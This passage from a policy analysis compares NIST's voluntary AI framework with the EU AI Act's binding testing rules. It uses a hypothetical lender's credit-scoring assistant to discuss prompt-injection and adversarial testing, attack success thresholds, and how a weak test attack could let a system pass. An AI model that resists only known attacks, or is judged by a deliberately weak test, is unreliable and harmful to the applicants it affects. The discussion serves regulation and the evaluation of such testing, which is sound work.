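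Some of the draft's definitions are narrower than a tester would want. An adversarial example must contain a "small perturbation", which would exclude a form that an applicant has half rewritten. The draft's definition of model evasion is wider and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The draft also defines prompt injection, both by the user and through documents. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This is sensible for unusual systems, but it could let a provider replace a strong attack with a weak one.

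### The new dates

The lender's duties under Article 15 were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them shortly before that date, mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

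Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that deploys its model in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Before relying on the exemption, it should settle with its supervisor whether retraining on new loans counts as such a change.

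The amendment also helps companies that buy AI from others. The maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers already had to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. If the lender's assistant is part of its credit-scoring system, the lender could use this rule to ask for access to run its own injection tests.

### US state laws and medical devices

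The US has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but several states regulate the developers of the largest models. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois SB 315 adds an audit requirement.

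These laws mainly concern catastrophic risks, and developers still choose most of their own tests and thresholds. A developer could break the law by skipping a test it had promised, while a rival that had promised less would comply. An audit that checks whether the company followed its written framework would catch the skipped test. To reveal a weak test, the auditor would also need permission to judge the framework itself or attack the model.

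Medical devices have a much longer history of binding tests. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before they go on sale. Since 2 February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for medical devices. This makes the standard part of US law, though manufacturers elsewhere may follow it by choice.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future updates to a model, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that meet those criteria without a new application each time. The regulator therefore agrees to the manufacturer's proposed pass mark before anyone has seen the results. For the lender, this would mean agreeing on the test matrix once and repeating the tests after every retraining.

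Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't require a new one. But for credit scoring, the lender does that assessment itself. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. A supervisor can check the lender later and order it to make changes, but nobody has to approve the model before it goes into use.

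### The two approaches compared

| | Voluntary: NIST's framework | Binding: Article 15 | Binding: Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who chooses to use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What to test | Validity, safety, security and resilience, as far as the user selects them | Accuracy, resilience to errors and resilience to attacks | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing |
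| Pass mark | The organisation sets it | "Appropriate"; the provider sets thresholds in advance, and standards may add criteria | No number; signatories of the code set acceptable risk levels |
| Evidence | Whatever the organisation documents | Technical documentation with signed and dated test reports, and instructions for use | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The provider itself for most listed uses, then national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
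| If the system fails | The organisation decides | Correction, withdrawal from the market or a fine | Required changes, restrictions or a fine |
| Speed of revision | Version 1.0 dates from 2023 and is under revision | First request for standards in 2023, first standard in 2026 | A code within a year of the Act's entry into force |

The requirements in the binding column are less strict for the lender than they look, because the lender tests its own model against its own thresholds under both approaches. But under the Act, someone with legal power can ask for the report, reject the threshold and impose a penalty.

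### One test report under both systems

Suppose the lender has finished the tests in its matrix and written a single report. The attacker with 1,000 queries succeeded on 4% of goals, below the 5% limit, and the extra attacker who had the model's weights succeeded on 60%.

| Part of the report | NIST's framework | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Results with missing fields and in a downturn | Evidence for validity and safety | Evidence for resilience to errors |
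| Attack success of 4% with queries | Evidence for security, once documented | Evidence for resilience to attacks, if the supervisor accepts the 5% limit |
| Attack success of 60% with the weights | The lender can document it and accept the risk | The lender also has to justify the remaining risk and show how it protects the weights |
| Error rate above the confidence threshold | Useful evidence that the system fails safely | Not required by name, but can serve as a declared accuracy metric |
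| Accuracy for different groups of applicants | Useful for the framework's fairness tests | Part of the technical documentation where the system targets those groups |
| Pass marks fixed before testing | Good practice | Required |
| Review by people who did not build the model | Expected | Not required for credit scoring |

One well-designed report can therefore supply the test evidence for both, so the lender shouldn't pay for two sets of experiments. The lender should write the report to meet the stricter requirement in each row, which is sometimes the voluntary one, as with independent assessors.

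The test report is only part of what the Act requires. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Stating 95% accuracy is not enough if accuracy falls to 85% when fields are missing in a recession. The lender also needs a risk management system, data controls, logs, human oversight, a quality management system and a declaration that the system complies, none of which a test report proves.

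Meeting the Act's requirements doesn't cover everything in NIST's framework either. Under the framework, organisations should also document the risks they can't measure and check whether their metrics work. A lender could comply with the Act without checking whether its test attack was strong enough to make a 4% success rate meaningful.

### Do binding standards come too late or freeze weak tests?

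Critics of binding standards can point to delays in producing them. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, and then replaced that request with one due on 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard in July 2026. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication of the cybersecurity standard, so even a short delay could require an extension.

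The legislation itself moved faster. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. The code of practice was also ready shortly before Article 55 began to apply. Binding law isn't always slow, but turning a broad duty into detailed technical requirements that many countries and companies can accept has been.

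A standard could also lock in a weak test. The agent that CAISI tested resisted most of the stored attacks but few of the new ones, so it could have passed a standard built around the stored attacks. The standardisation request adds to this risk because it defines the state of the art as accepted good practice. That definition doesn't necessarily include experimental research, where new attacks often appear first.

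The draft cybersecurity standard reduces the danger by making providers identify the relevant attacks themselves, but two providers could then follow the same standard and run attacks of very different strength. A better solution would be to put the rules that age slowly in the standard and update the attacks separately. The standard could require an attacker who knows the defence, a curve of the attack's success rate against the number of attempts, and proof that the attack works on an undefended model. A public list, updated every few months, could name the minimum set of attacks.

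### Do voluntary promises survive competition?

One argument for binding rules is that without them, a developer that tests thoroughly can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose thorough testing costs a developer €2 million and delays a release by a month, during which a rival that skips the tests takes €10 million of its business. The developer loses €12 million in total. If both had to test, each would pay only €2 million. Even a developer that wants to test may skip it if it can't rely on its rival to do the same. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this pattern.

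However, testing doesn't always put a company at a competitive disadvantage. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission accepts that businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, and presents the rules as a way to make substandard operators improve. The lender has a strong reason to test for wrongly granted loans, because it bears the loss. It has much less reason to test for wrongful refusals, which may hurt the applicant far more than the lender. Voluntary testing is therefore most likely to fall short where someone other than the company bears the harm.

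A binding rule solves this problem only if it covers the rivals and someone enforces it. The AI Act helps by covering foreign companies that sell in the EU. But if supervisors cannot recognise a weak attack, a careless lender can submit a report with good results and gain the same cost advantage as before. A supervisor could reduce this risk by running a small set of its own attacks on a sample of the systems it oversees.
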